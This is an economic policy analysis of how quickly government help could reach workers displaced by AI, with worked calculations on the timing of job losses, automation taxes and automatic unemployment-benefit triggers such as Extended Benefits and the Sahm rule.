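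The estimates of who could adapt also look less reassuring in this case. Manning and Aguirre measure how transferable an occupation's skills are by comparing them with the skills that every other occupation needs:

Transferability of occupation i = Σⱼ [ Eⱼ × Sᵢⱼ × (1 + gⱼ) ] / Σⱼ [ Eⱼ × (1 + gⱼ) ]

Here Eⱼ is the number of jobs in occupation j, Sᵢⱼ is how similar its skills are to those of occupation i, and gⱼ is its projected growth to 2034. For example, a web designer might be able to move only into software testing or teaching, each with a million jobs and no projected growth. If the similarity is 0.9 for testing and 0.5 for teaching, transferability is 0.7. If AI then eliminates software testing, only teaching is left, with a similarity of 0.5.

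The adaptive capacity formula accounts for AI only to the extent that the government's growth projections do. Web designers get the highest possible score, but both web design and software testing are highly exposed to AI. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that AI could make whole sets of skills redundant across many occupations, which would leave people with transferable skills less able to adapt than their scores imply. In that case, many of the 26.5 million workers who seem well placed to adapt could turn out not to be.

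Help that doesn't depend on the prospects of a particular occupation is therefore better suited to long-lasting change. Wage insurance has that advantage, but it is of no use if there are no jobs to take.

### Who gets the gains

Most of these differences make timely help harder, but AI's benefits could plausibly outweigh them. When production moved to China, much of the resulting income went to Chinese companies and workers, whom the United States could not tax directly. An American insurance company that automates its claims department still has its offices, customers and profits in the United States. Many leading AI companies are also American, so the government can tax both the sellers of the technology and the businesses that save money by using it.

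AI could create jobs as well as destroy them. Manning and Aguirre describe three effects that economists expect from a new technology. It replaces people in some tasks. It lowers costs, which can raise sales enough that companies need more people for the tasks that remain. And it creates new tasks, such as checking AI's work or connecting it to a company's records. If the second and third effects are large enough, total employment rises. Clark told the Senate hearing that AI was changing far more jobs than it was replacing.

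Fast growth would help displaced workers more than any program could, because employers would compete to hire them. The TAA courses that people finished during the Great Recession might have been worthwhile in a boom. The people most exposed to AI also have, on average, more savings and more widely useful skills than the factory workers of 2000 did, so fewer of them would need help, and a richer government could afford to be generous to those who did.

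This is a good argument that the country could pay for help, but a weaker one that help would come on time. The current tax system relies heavily on wages. Suppose an employer replaces a clerk earning $60,000 with software that costs $20,000 a year. The employer saves about $44,600, including its share of payroll tax, and pays about $9,400 of that in federal corporate tax at the 21% rate. But the government loses about $9,200 in payroll taxes on the clerk's wage, as well as her income tax. Unless the software company makes a large taxable profit or the clerk soon finds another job, federal revenue falls just when she needs support. Congress could tax AI profits more heavily, and Dunn suggests that states charge AI companies license fees to fund benefits, but either would require a new law.

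TAA fell short because Congress chose to cap its training funds, not because the country lacked the income to pay for more. New jobs may also go mostly to newcomers rather than to the people who lost the old ones, as happened in places exposed to Chinese imports.

Congress also had regular occasions to help workers hurt by trade, because presidents wanted authority to negotiate trade deals and members could demand that help in return. They did so in 2002 and again, Dunn notes, under President Obama. Employers don't need a vote in Congress to adopt AI. The nearest equivalent to a vote on trade authority may be one on a federal law to override state AI rules, which Congress has considered. Members could demand help for displaced workers in return for passing it.

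## How much job loss comes before help arrives: a worked calculation

The calculation below combines the delay estimates from TAA with the three speed cases for AI. It is an original illustration, not a forecast. For a given eventual total of lost jobs, it works out the share lost before help starts.

### The formula

We assume job losses follow an S-curve, building slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. D is the number of years they take to go from 10% to 90% of their final level. L is the number of years from the 10% point until help starts.

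If job losses follow a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, the ratio of jobs already lost to jobs still to be lost grows by the same percentage every year.

1. At the 10% point this ratio is 10 to 90, or 1/9.
2. At the 90% point it is 90 to 10, or 9, so it grows 81-fold in D years.
3. After L years it has grown by a factor of 81^(L/D), which makes it 81^(L/D) / 9.
4. If the ratio is r, the share already lost is r / (1 + r).

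Putting these together:

Share lost = 1 / (1 + 9 × 81^(−L/D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.197 − 4.394 L/D))

The two versions are equal because the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.197 and the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.394. With a delay of 3 years and a transition of 5, the ratio grows by a factor of 81^0.6, or about 14. Dividing by 9 gives 1.55, and 1.55 / 2.55 is 61%.

| Delay before help starts | 20-year transition | 10-year transition | 5-year transition |
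|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (low estimate from TAA) | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| 1 year | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| 3 years (middle estimate from TAA) | 18% | 29% | 61% |
| 8 years (high estimate from TAA) | 39% | 79% | 99% |

All of these shares include the 10% of losses that occur before the delay begins. If AI eventually eliminates 15 million jobs, the losses by the time help begins are 2.7 million, 4.4 million or 9.1 million in the middle row. The median delay becomes 4.4 years if the 2009 expansion of TAA is counted from China's entry to the World Trade Organization, and the shares are then 23%, 43% and 84%.

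The share of job losses that happen before help arrives depends only on L/D, the delay divided by the length of the transition. A one-year delay in a 5-year transition therefore gives the same share as a four-year delay in a 20-year one (21%), and halving the delay has the same effect as doubling the length of the transition. When the delay is a quarter of the transition time, the share is 25%. To keep the share from going above that, help would have to arrive within 5 years in the slow case, 2.5 years in the middle case and 15 months in the fast case. The middle TAA delay is short enough only for the slow case.

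The speed of job loss has little effect on how long people wait for help, but many more people wait in the fast case. Those who lose their jobs during a three-year delay wait 1.3 to 1.4 years on average in all three cases.

### Changing the assumptions

Starting the delay at 10% is arbitrary, and the results depend heavily on that choice. The table shows the results for different starting points, with the delay held at three years.

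| Share already lost when the clock starts | 20-year transition | 10-year transition | 5-year transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| 5% | 9% | 16% | 42% |
| 10% | 18% | 29% | 61% |
| 25% | 39% | 55% | 82% |

If the total is 15 million, the 10% point is 1.5 million jobs. That is about the low estimate for the China shock, and economists were slow to document the local damage from that shock, so a government might well start after that point. But senators have already introduced bills about AI and jobs, probably well before the 10% point. If one of them passed soon, the top rows would be more accurate.

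Job losses may also come in bursts. Suppose a 10-year transition includes a two-year recession in which half of all the losses happen, with the rest spread evenly. If the recession comes at the start, about 64% of the losses have happened after three years, instead of 29%. If it starts in year five, only 21% have happened by year three, and help is ready before the recession. A recession might also shorten the delay, because Congress acts faster when unemployment jumps.

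The calculation assumes the same total job loss at every speed, which probably makes slow transitions look worse than they are. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) points out that a gradual fall in demand for a skill lets some workers retire and new ones choose other fields. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, about 2,000 of whom retire each year, and it has to shrink by 30,000. Over 20 years it loses 1,500 jobs a year, and retirements cover all of them. Over 5 years it loses 6,000 a year, so employers have to lay off about 20,000 people. In both cases, young people who would have replaced the retirees miss out on those jobs.

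Some jobs come back, and many workers find other jobs before help arrives. Suppose half of those still without comparable work find it each year. After a three-year delay, the people still in need would equal about 5% of the eventual job losses in the slow case, 10% in the middle case and 25% in the fast case. These shares are much lower than the earlier 18%, 29% and 61%, but the fast-case share is now about five times the slow-case share, up from about three and a half times. Many of the people who no longer need help will also have gone a year or more without a proper wage.

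People probably wouldn't find work equally quickly in all three cases, though. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this problem with the same kind of S-curve, also starting at 10%. In his model, displaced workers queue for limited places in retraining and similar services. When the queue is long, people wait longer, and more of them give up and leave the labor force for disability benefits or early retirement. He compares two transitions in which AI eventually takes over 35% of the work. The share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good is 8% when the transition takes 14.6 years and 26% when it takes 4.4 years. The 8% comes from survey data on displaced workers, but the capacity of these services is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. With half that capacity, the shares are 24% for the slower transition and 45% for the faster one.

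Help that starts on time can still fail people if there isn't enough of it. A TAA office that opened on the first day of a fast transition could have the same backlog that TAA had in 2009.

### Can late payments make up for the wait?

A government can back-date payments. If a new program owes a worker $400 a week and starts 68 weeks after she lost her job, it can send her about $27,000 in one payment. Back-dating doesn't change the share of jobs lost before help arrives, but it reduces each person's loss.

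Two studies of late unemployment benefits suggest that this only partly makes up for the delay. Gelman, Orlando and Patki, in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption*, used bank transaction data and found that people waiting for benefits cut their spending by about half the income they had lost. When the money came as a lump sum, they spent more of it on expensive, rarely bought items, mainly durable goods. A late payment can cover a purchase someone postponed, such as replacing a broken refrigerator, but it can't make up for skipped meals. JPMorgan Chase's *Consumption Effects of Unemployment Insurance during the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that households that waited two months for benefits in 2020 cut spending by 20% compared with employed people. Those paid soon after losing their jobs showed no such decline.

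Both studies measure spending during delays in an existing program, when people could reasonably expect the money to come. Someone waiting for Congress to create a program doesn't know whether she will ever be paid, so she may cut back more, sell her house or take the first job she finds. Back-dating works even less well for services, because career advice in 2030 can't change a decision she made in 2028.

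### Preparing now or waiting for evidence

Waiting lets a government see which workers AI actually displaces and design help for them. Dynan and colleagues consider this an important advantage, but point out that data collection, analysis and political agreement all take time, and serious problems can develop in the meantime. They suggest starting with small programs, such as a modernized TAA, that the government could expand quickly if things got worse.

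They do not estimate what it would cost to prepare for a shock that never comes, though they think it might not be much. An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose Congress spends $200 million a year for ten years on keeping staff, rules and payment systems ready, and the program wastes another $1 billion on people who would have done just as well without it, for a total of $3 billion. If AI does eliminate 15 million jobs, help starts after one year instead of three. Suppose also that half of the eligible workers use it, as with TAA, and that getting it on time is worth $5,000 to each of them.

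| | 20-year transition | 10-year transition | 5-year transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers laid off between year one and year three | 0.8 million | 2.2 million | 6.0 million |
| Workers who use the help | 0.4 million | 1.1 million | 3.0 million |
| Value of getting it on time | $2.1 billion | $5.5 billion | $14.9 billion |
| Chance of such job losses needed to justify $3 billion | Not worth it at any chance | 55% | 20% |

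Someone who expects a slow transition could reasonably wait, but someone who sees a one-in-four chance of a fast one should prepare. The example understates the case for preparing because it leaves out workers laid off before the end of year one, who would also get help two years sooner. Valuing timely help at $5,000 a person is plausible, since eligibility for wage insurance raised older workers' earnings by $18,000 over four years. But if timely help were worth only $500 a person, preparing would lose money at all three speeds.

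Wage insurance pays out only when someone takes a lower-paid job, so it costs little if AI displaces few people. Training is riskier because AI may take over the new occupation too. A government could therefore set up wage insurance and the payment systems early, and choose training courses once it knows more about which jobs are growing.

A program that starts too early can also take the wrong form. If Congress wrote a law for people whose employers say AI replaced them, it could spend years and millions of dollars on a system that excludes new graduates and most of the people laid off. Members might then feel they had dealt with the problem. Starting small limits the money at risk but doesn't entirely remove this danger.

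### Slowing adoption instead

The share of job losses that come before help arrives depends only on the ratio of the delay to the length of the transition, so a government could also reduce that share by making the transition longer. Several economists argue that governments should sometimes do this, for reasons beyond the timing of aid.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models a new technology that pushes down wages in the jobs it can do. Workers in those jobs escape the lower wages only when they find other work. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that US workers in routine jobs moved to other work at a rate of 2.7% a year, so fewer than a quarter would have moved after ten years. They conclude that a temporary tax on the technologies that replaced routine workers, set at 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995 and then falling toward zero, would have made the country better off overall. The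 tax would have raised the affected workers' welfare by the equivalent of 2–4% of their consumption and lowered everyone else's by 1–2%.

A small tax can do this because it first stops the projects that save the least. Suppose a machine costs $49,000 a year and replaces a worker who earns $50,000. A 5% tax raises the machine's cost to $51,450, so the employer keeps the worker. The economy forgoes a saving of only $1,000, and the worker keeps her whole wage for now. An employer who can do the same job with a $20,000 machine still buys it and pays $1,000 in tax.

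The best speed depends on how fast workers can move to other jobs. Lehr and Restrepo apply the same model to Colombia, which removed most of its protection against imports within about two years from 1990. They estimate that workers changed industries at about 3% a year, and that tariffs in 2000 should still have been a quarter of their original level. The sudden cut would have been right only if workers had changed industries at about 20% a year.

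Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that automation can be too fast even for a government that doesn't care about inequality. A displaced worker may expect her income to recover eventually, but she can't borrow much against it, so a dollar in the first few years is worth far more to her than a dollar later. Companies ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate. In the model, which is fitted to US data since 1980, the best policy is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, reaches 7% after a decade and disappears by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway, rather than 16.

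Slowing a 5-year transition in the same proportion would make it last about 7 years. If help took 3 years to arrive, the share of jobs lost before then would fall from 61% to 43%. Delivering help in about 2.2 years instead of 3 would reduce the share by the same amount without slowing the technology.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that companies will automate too much for a different reason, which is that workers are also customers. If ten equal companies sell to the same people, a company that replaces its staff keeps all the savings but bears only about a tenth of the lost spending. All ten may therefore automate even though each would be better off if they all held back. The paper proposes a tax on automation equal to the harm to other companies, and the revenue could pay for retraining. Replacing displaced workers' incomes shrinks the problem, so prompt help would weaken this case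 for a tax.

### What slowing would cost

Slower automation also delays cheaper goods and higher output. Levy Yeyati calculates that the 4.4-year transition is better than the 14.6-year one if AI's productivity gain is above 7.2%. This assumes that time outside work has some value to people who leave the labor force. If only market output counts, the required gain is 12%. In two scenarios that he bases on OECD estimates, the gain is about 4.1% and 9.4%, so on the first measure the fast transition is worthwhile only in the second. With twice the retraining capacity, the required gain drops to 3.4%, and the fast transition is worthwhile in both.

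Lehr and Restrepo distinguish taxing a technology from inventing it more slowly. They estimate that if routine automation had advanced at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax. The same slowdown in Chinese imports would have lowered welfare by 0.05%. Slower invention takes away the large savings along with the small ones, and it raises no revenue. A cap on AI research would therefore be harder to defend on these grounds than a temporary tax on replacing workers.

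The tax also makes some people worse off. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that it raises welfare by 0.80% for workers whose jobs are automated, but lowers it by 0.19% for other workers and by 0.08% for future generations. A tax also keeps wages higher in shrinking occupations, which gives people less reason to leave them. Lehr and Restrepo find that the tax should end sooner if workers respond strongly to these higher wages.

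In both models, it would be better to send money directly to displaced workers if the government could identify them and pay them enough. The case for a tax rests on the difficulty of doing that. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that, to match the benefit of their tax, wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 for the average worker whose job is automated, and the total cost would far exceed TAA's budget. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, similarly find that influencing the direction of technology is worth more when safety nets work badly. But once technology has reduced the value of labor past a certain point, redistribution does more good. AEI's *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* partly credits the safety net and wider access to education for the United States having handled the computer age better than Britain handled its first factories.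 On that view, better institutions are an alternative to slowing technological change.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to AI. The models are based on how slowly routine and factory workers changed jobs in past decades. The case for slowing is weaker if the people exposed to AI can change jobs faster, and stronger if AI also takes over the jobs they would have moved to.

Anthropic, which sells AI, supports rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reaches about 10%, but says they must apply to every company because one that slows down alone would lose its market to the others. Congress would have to pass these rules, so they would face the same decision delay as help for workers. Lehr and Restrepo's tax helps most in the early years, by giving people time to save and look for other jobs. If Congress took three years to enact the tax during a five-year transition,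 61% of the job losses would already have happened.

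## Automatic triggers: how they are built and how existing ones have performed

The United States has had an automatic trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970, but Congress has still passed emergency benefit laws for every recession since, except the short one in 1980. Either triggers do little to shorten the wait for help, or Congress designed this one badly.

### The parts of a trigger

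A trigger has seven parts. The table shows them for the Extended Benefits program in states that use their total unemployment rate, meaning the share of the labor force that is out of work and looking for a job.

| Part | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The state's total unemployment rate |
| Threshold | 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years |
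| Averaging period | Three months |
| Action | Up to 13 more weeks of payments for people who have used up regular UI |
| Funding | Half federal and half state, from payroll taxes |
| Override | No official can block it, but a state legislature can decline to adopt this version or repeal it |
| Off switch | The rate stops meeting the threshold, after at least 13 weeks |

Regular unemployment insurance needs no trigger because a worker who loses her job can claim it in a boom or a slump. If layoffs double, spending roughly doubles without anyone checking an indicator. Governments use triggers for help they don't want to offer all the time, such as extra months of benefits.

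A promise to consider acting can look like a trigger because it also has an indicator and a threshold. The European fund's layoff threshold, for example, only allows a government to apply for money.

### False alarms and late firing

A low threshold triggers help early in a recession, but also during small, temporary rises in unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has five recessions in 40 years, and that unemployment rises by 0.2 percentage points a month in each. It also has four blips, in which unemployment rises by 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 points and then falls back. Each month of recession without help does $1 billion of harm, and each false alarm wastes $2 billion.

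| Threshold (rise in unemployment) | Months until it fires in a recession | False alarms | Cost of delay | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 2 | 4 | $10 billion | $8 billion | $18 billion |
| 0.5 points | 3 | 1 | $15 billion | $2 billion | $17 billion |
| 0.7 points | 4 | 0 | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |

The middle threshold is best here, but that result depends on the cost of a false alarm. If each false alarm wasted $0.5 billion, the total would be $12 billion for the lowest threshold, $15.5 billion for the middle one and $20 billion for the highest, so the lowest would be best. A trigger for cheap, narrowly targeted help can therefore be more sensitive than one that sends money to everybody. Extra weeks of UI cost fairly little in a false alarm, because few people run out of regular benefits when jobs are easy to find.

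### Extended Benefits: on late and off early

Every state must also use a version of the trigger based on its insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people claiming regular UI divided by the number of workers UI covers, averaged over 13 weeks. In the formulas below, I is the insured rate and U is the total rate. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the rates for the same weeks or months one and two years earlier.

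Insured version: I ≥ 5% and I ≥ 1.2 × (I₁ + I₂) / 2

Total version: U ≥ 6.5% and U ≥ 1.1 × (the lower of U₁ and U₂)

The Congressional Research Service describes two variants. A state may choose to pay extended benefits whenever its insured unemployment rate reaches 6%, regardless of the rate in earlier years. States that use the total unemployment rate pay for 20 weeks instead of 13 when that rate reaches 8% and meets the same comparison with earlier years.

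That comparison, known as a look-back, can end benefits while unemployment is still high. Suppose a state's unemployment rate jumps from 5% to 10% and stays there. In the first two years, the lower of the two earlier rates is 5%, so the state needs a rate of only 6.5% to qualify. In the third year, both earlier rates are 10%, so the state needs a rate of 11%, and benefits stop even though unemployment hasn't fallen.

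Bell, Hedin and colleagues report in *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* that California's Extended Benefits began in March 2009, with unemployment at 9.7%, and ended in May 2012, with unemployment at 10.9%. Congress had by then let states compare current unemployment with rates from the past three years instead of two, but this only delayed the cutoff. Nearly 100,000 Californians stopped receiving the benefits. When Extended Benefits end in a state, payments stop for everyone at once, including people partway through their extra weeks.

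Look-backs also work poorly when unemployment rises slowly and steadily. If unemployment starts at 4% and rises by 0.3 points a year, it takes more than eight years to reach 6.5% and turn the trigger on. The trigger turns off about four months later, once the rate passes 6.6%, because a rise of 0.6 points in two years is no longer a 10% increase. Unemployment can then keep rising at that pace for years without turning the trigger on again.

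Researchers cited by Bell and colleagues think Congress included the look-back mainly as an easy way to allow for the seasons, since comparing this January with last January avoids having to adjust each state's weekly claims. In 1994, a federal advisory council recommended dropping look-backs because it thought they made the program start too late and stop too early, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014).

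The insured rate is also flawed because, since the early 1980s, it has left out people who have moved from regular UI to extended or emergency benefits. It can therefore fall because people have been out of work for a long time. Extended Benefits switched off in Minnesota in December 2020 when the state's official rate fell to 4.80%. Bell and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been 7.41% with everyone on extensions included. They found the same problem in 32 states and territories by late March 2021, with at least 314,841 people on Extended Benefits before the switch-off.

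The total rate avoids this flaw, and the Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* found that triggers based on it cover substantially more of the people who run out of regular benefits. But only ten states had adopted such a trigger before the pandemic.

### Two races with Congress

The Great Recession began in December 2007. Congress passed emergency benefits in June 2008, and they started the next month, with up to 13 extra weeks in every state. California's Extended Benefits began more than eight months later. The state's unemployment rate was already 3.2 points above the 6.5% threshold, so the unemployment data can't have caused the delay. California probably adopted the trigger based on the total unemployment rate only after the federal government began paying the full cost of Extended Benefits in February 2009.

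In 2020 Congress also acted before Extended Benefits switched on, but the gap was much shorter. Congress created the pandemic programs on March 27, and the Department of Labor announced Extended Benefits for Minnesota on May 3 and for California on May 10. The benefits switched on in every state except South Dakota at some point that year.

Those five or six weeks mattered little to people who had just lost their jobs, because Extended Benefits add payments at the end of a claim. A Minnesotan whose first week of benefits ended on March 28, 2020, would have used up her 26 weeks of regular UI on September 19 and 13 weeks of emergency benefits on December 19. The trigger had turned on Extended Benefits months before she needed them, but December 19 was the last day for which Minnesota paid them. Congress had to make up for this failure with a new law, which extended the emergency benefits eight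 days later.

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* concludes that Extended Benefits have played an "exceedingly limited role" in recessions because their triggers are flawed. The evidence from 2009 to 2021 supports that, but Congress could fix the flaws by counting people on extensions in the insured unemployment rate, dropping the look-back and requiring every state to use the total unemployment rate.

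An automatic trigger still needs a rule for when benefits end, and small differences in that rule have large effects. The Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid* found that 14 states would still have offered longer benefits in 2015 if benefits had stopped when unemployment fell to 6%, and 29 would have with a cutoff of 5%.

### The Sahm rule

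Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed a simpler trigger in 2019. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, she proposed that the government send everyone a payment when national unemployment rises by half a percentage point. The indicator is:

Sahm indicator = (average unemployment rate over the latest three months) − (lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months)

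The Sahm rule triggers when the unemployment rate rises by 0.5 percentage points. The proposed payments would total 0.7% of GDP, with further payments in later years only if unemployment had risen by at least 2 points in total. In July 2020, more than 150 economists, including Sahm, signed a letter asking Congress for automatic triggers for cash payments (Fortune, 2020). Congress has never tied spending to the rule, so it has a record only as a recession indicator.

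The Sahm rule has performed well as a recession signal in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) finds that it fired by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It also fired shortly before two of them, in December 1959 and October 1969, and once when no recession was near, in November 1976. Other researchers count no false alarms between 1960 and 2022, probably because they use slightly different data.

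The Sahm rule was triggered again in July 2024, but no recession followed. The unemployment rate had been 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.60%, which put the indicator at 0.53. Sahm had told Fortune (2024) that "this time really could be different", because immigration and people moving in and out of the labor force were affecting the unemployment rate.

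If Congress had enacted her plan, the false alarm would have cost around $200 billion, because the payments were set at 0.7% of GDP and US GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024. The rule also came close to not firing. The encyclopedia entry *Sahm rule* reports that the analyst Mike Shedlock used less heavily rounded unemployment rates and got 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold.

The signal was false as a sign of recession, but unemployment had risen. The Congressional Research Service notes that about a third of the increase over the previous year came from people entering or reentering the labor force, while layoffs stayed low. Graduates who can't find a first job would produce the same pattern. A rule designed to detect the effects of AI on hiring should perhaps respond to it, even though a recession rule should not.

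Using a second indicator can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold. In *Has the Recession Started?* (2024), Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez measure how far job vacancies have fallen from their recent peak as well as how far unemployment has risen. They use the smaller of the two changes, so a blip in one series alone doesn't trigger the rule. This lets them lower the threshold to 0.3 percentage points and still identify every US recession from 1960 to 2022 with no false alarms. They chose the threshold knowing when those recessions had happened, so this record is limited evidence of how well the rule would detect future ones.

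A threshold set for one country may not work in another. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) applies the Sahm rule to Japan with the same half-point threshold used in the United States and finds that it detects only 4 of 11 recessions.

### The safeguard against Chinese imports

When Congress made China's low tariff rates permanent in October 2000, it added a safeguard, Section 421 of the Trade Act. It required the president to raise tariffs or otherwise restrict imports from China if a surge in them was a significant cause of material injury to an American industry. He could decline if he found that the cost to the economy would be "clearly greater" than the benefit, or that acting would seriously harm national security.

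Companies, trade associations and unions could all file petitions. The International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, then had 60 days to decide whether imports were causing the harm and 20 more to send its report to the president. The US Trade Representative, who negotiates for the president, had 55 days to consult China, hear from the public and recommend a response. The president then had 15 days to decide, so the process could take up to 150 days in all.

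The outcomes below come from GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2005) and the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Tire Imports*.

| Product | Did the commission find harm? | President's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestal actuators (seat lifts for mobility scooters) | Yes, 3–2 | Refused, January 2003 |
| Wire hangers | Yes, 5–0 | Refused, April 2003 |
| Brake drums and rotors | No, 4–0 | None needed |
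| Waterworks fittings | Yes, 6–0 | Refused, March 2004 |
| Mattress innersprings | No, 6–0 | None needed |
| Steel pipe | Yes | Refused |
| Tires | Yes, 4–2 | Granted, September 2009 |

Presidents refused relief in four of the five cases in which the commission found harm, although the House committee responsible for the law had wanted a presumption in favor of relief. When the actuator manufacturer sued, the courts held that the law gave the president broad discretion, and an appeals court ruled that judges could not review how he used it.

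The refusals also discouraged other companies. Trade lawyers told GAO they were reluctant to bring more cases, and nobody filed a petition between March 2004 and August 2005, while Chinese imports were growing fast.

The tire case shows that the process could be quick. The steelworkers' union filed its petition on April 20, 2009, and the commission voted in its favor 59 days later. President Obama announced the tariffs 144 days after the petition, and they took effect 15 days after that. They started at 35%, below the 55% the commission had recommended, and fell to 25% in the third year. But this was the first relief granted under Section 421, and it came almost eight years after China joined the World Trade Organization. The provision expired in December 2013.

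However, President Bush may have been right to refuse. One reason he gave in all three cases GAO reviewed was that imports from other countries would replace those from China. *The Impact of the China Tire Safeguard* (Chung and Lee, 2019) found that this happened with tires. It compared the US tire industry with a weighted mix of other industries that had followed the same path before the tariffs. Imports of Chinese tires fell by 62% in one quarter, but imports from elsewhere made up the difference. Employment and wages at American tire makers were no higher than they would have been without the tariffs, while US producers' tire prices rose by up to 10%.

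A fully automatic version would have imposed tariffs in all five cases, perhaps with equally poor results. Discretion let presidents avoid a remedy that might not work, but workers could not count on getting help. Congress could have reduced this conflict by making a different action automatic, such as faster TAA decisions, which would not have raised prices or shifted imports to other countries. The commission recommended faster decisions in the tire, hanger and waterworks cases, but these also depended on the president.

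### How much of the delay a trigger removes

A trigger saves the most time at the decision stage. A 2008 House bill would have used a trigger that was met when the number of unemployed people was at least 1 million higher than a year earlier. The Congressional Research Service compared when this condition was first met with when Congress's emergency benefits began.

| Recession began | Months until unemployment was up by 1 million | Months until emergency benefits began | Difference |
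|---|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| July 1990 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| March 2001 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| December 2007 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The actual time saved would be about a month less, because each month's unemployment figure comes out the following month. Some of the wait in 1991 was due to President George H. W. Bush, who signed a benefit extension that August but did not declare the budget emergency needed to activate it, then vetoed another bill in October.

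Automatic triggers still have to wait for some statistics, and start-up and claim delays remain unless the government also keeps staff and systems ready. The 2009 expansion of TAA gives a sense of how long these delays are. A law already in place could have widened the program once the Sahm rule was triggered, using figures available by month five of the recession.

| Part of the delay, in months | What happened | With a trigger | With a trigger and trained staff in reserve |
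|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and decision | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Start-up | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claim | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 13 | 6 |

The last column assumes that the department could meet its 40-day limit for petitions. The trigger would then shorten the delay by nine months, and the reserve staff would shorten it by another seven. In the 5-year transition, with the delay measured from the point when 10% of the losses have happened, the share of job losses that occur before help arrives would fall from 36% to 22% with the trigger, and to 15% with both.

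These triggers depend on a sudden rise in unemployment. In the 20-year case for AI, employers eliminate about 600,000 jobs a year, or 0.35% of a labor force of 170 million. Even if none of those workers found another job, these losses alone would never push the Sahm indicator to 0.5. To reach that threshold, about 70% of each year's displaced workers would have to stay unemployed in the 10-year case, and about 35% in the 5-year case. The triggers would therefore probably miss the 20-year transition and might well miss the 10-year one.

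A statewide rate can also hide a local shock. Triggers for smaller areas would help, but the Congressional Research Service points out that local data are less reliable and that states have no system for paying different benefits in different places.

### Objections to triggers

The statistics used in triggers are imprecise, and agencies revise them. Michigan lost its Extended Benefits in April 2021 because its unemployment rate was 6.4%, just below the 6.5% threshold. That difference is well within the usual error of a state estimate, and about 10% of the state's workers were still claiming regular or extended benefits. A law can reduce these problems by using the first published figure, so that no money has to be returned after later revisions, and by reducing help in steps. The 13-week minimum for Extended Benefits stops the program from switching on and off every month, but payments still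 end abruptly.

Governments can also influence the indicator, deliberately or not. A state that makes UI harder to claim lowers its insured unemployment rate, which makes Extended Benefits less likely to start there. States also have a financial reason not to adopt the trigger based on the total unemployment rate, since they normally pay half the cost of the benefits. When the federal government paid the full cost during the pandemic, 13 states adopted that trigger temporarily, with its end date tied to the federal funding. The national unemployment rate is much harder to manipulate because it comes from a federal household survey.

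The 2024 false alarm shows that cost is a fair objection to triggers for large universal payments. It is a weaker objection to triggers for unemployment benefits, because the usual alternative has been an emergency law, which is also expensive. The 2008 program at first offered extra weeks of benefits in every state, whatever its unemployment rate, and Congress kept renewing it until December 2013. The 1994 advisory council called such temporary extensions "extremely inefficient" because they were badly timed and targeted. Longer benefits can also make people search less hard for work, though the Congressional Research Service describes research that found this effect to be fairly small.

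A later legislature can change any trigger. Congress suspended the look-back for Extended Benefits seven times between 1972 and 1976 to keep benefits available in states where unemployment had stayed high. The program originally had a national trigger as well, which switched on benefits in every state from February 1975 to July 1977 and again from July 1980 to January 1981. Congress abolished it in 1981 and raised the thresholds for states, making benefits harder to trigger. A recession began that July, and emergency benefits did not start until September 1982.

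## Triggers proposed for job loss from AI

Since July 2025, members of Congress and two leading AI companies have proposed triggers that would start or enlarge help for workers. None is in force, and every proposal with a stated threshold uses an unemployment rate. The bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, but the bills would have to start over.

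### Longer unemployment benefits

The most detailed proposal comes from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee. His July 2025 bill would repair the existing Extended Benefits program. The Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) explains that a state would pay 13 extra weeks when any one of these conditions held:

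- The unemployment rate, either in the state or nationally, averages at least 5.5% over three months.
- The national three-month average is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the preceding 12 months, which is essentially the Sahm rule.
- The state's insured unemployment rate is at least 5%.

The extra weeks would increase to 26 when unemployment reached 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%.

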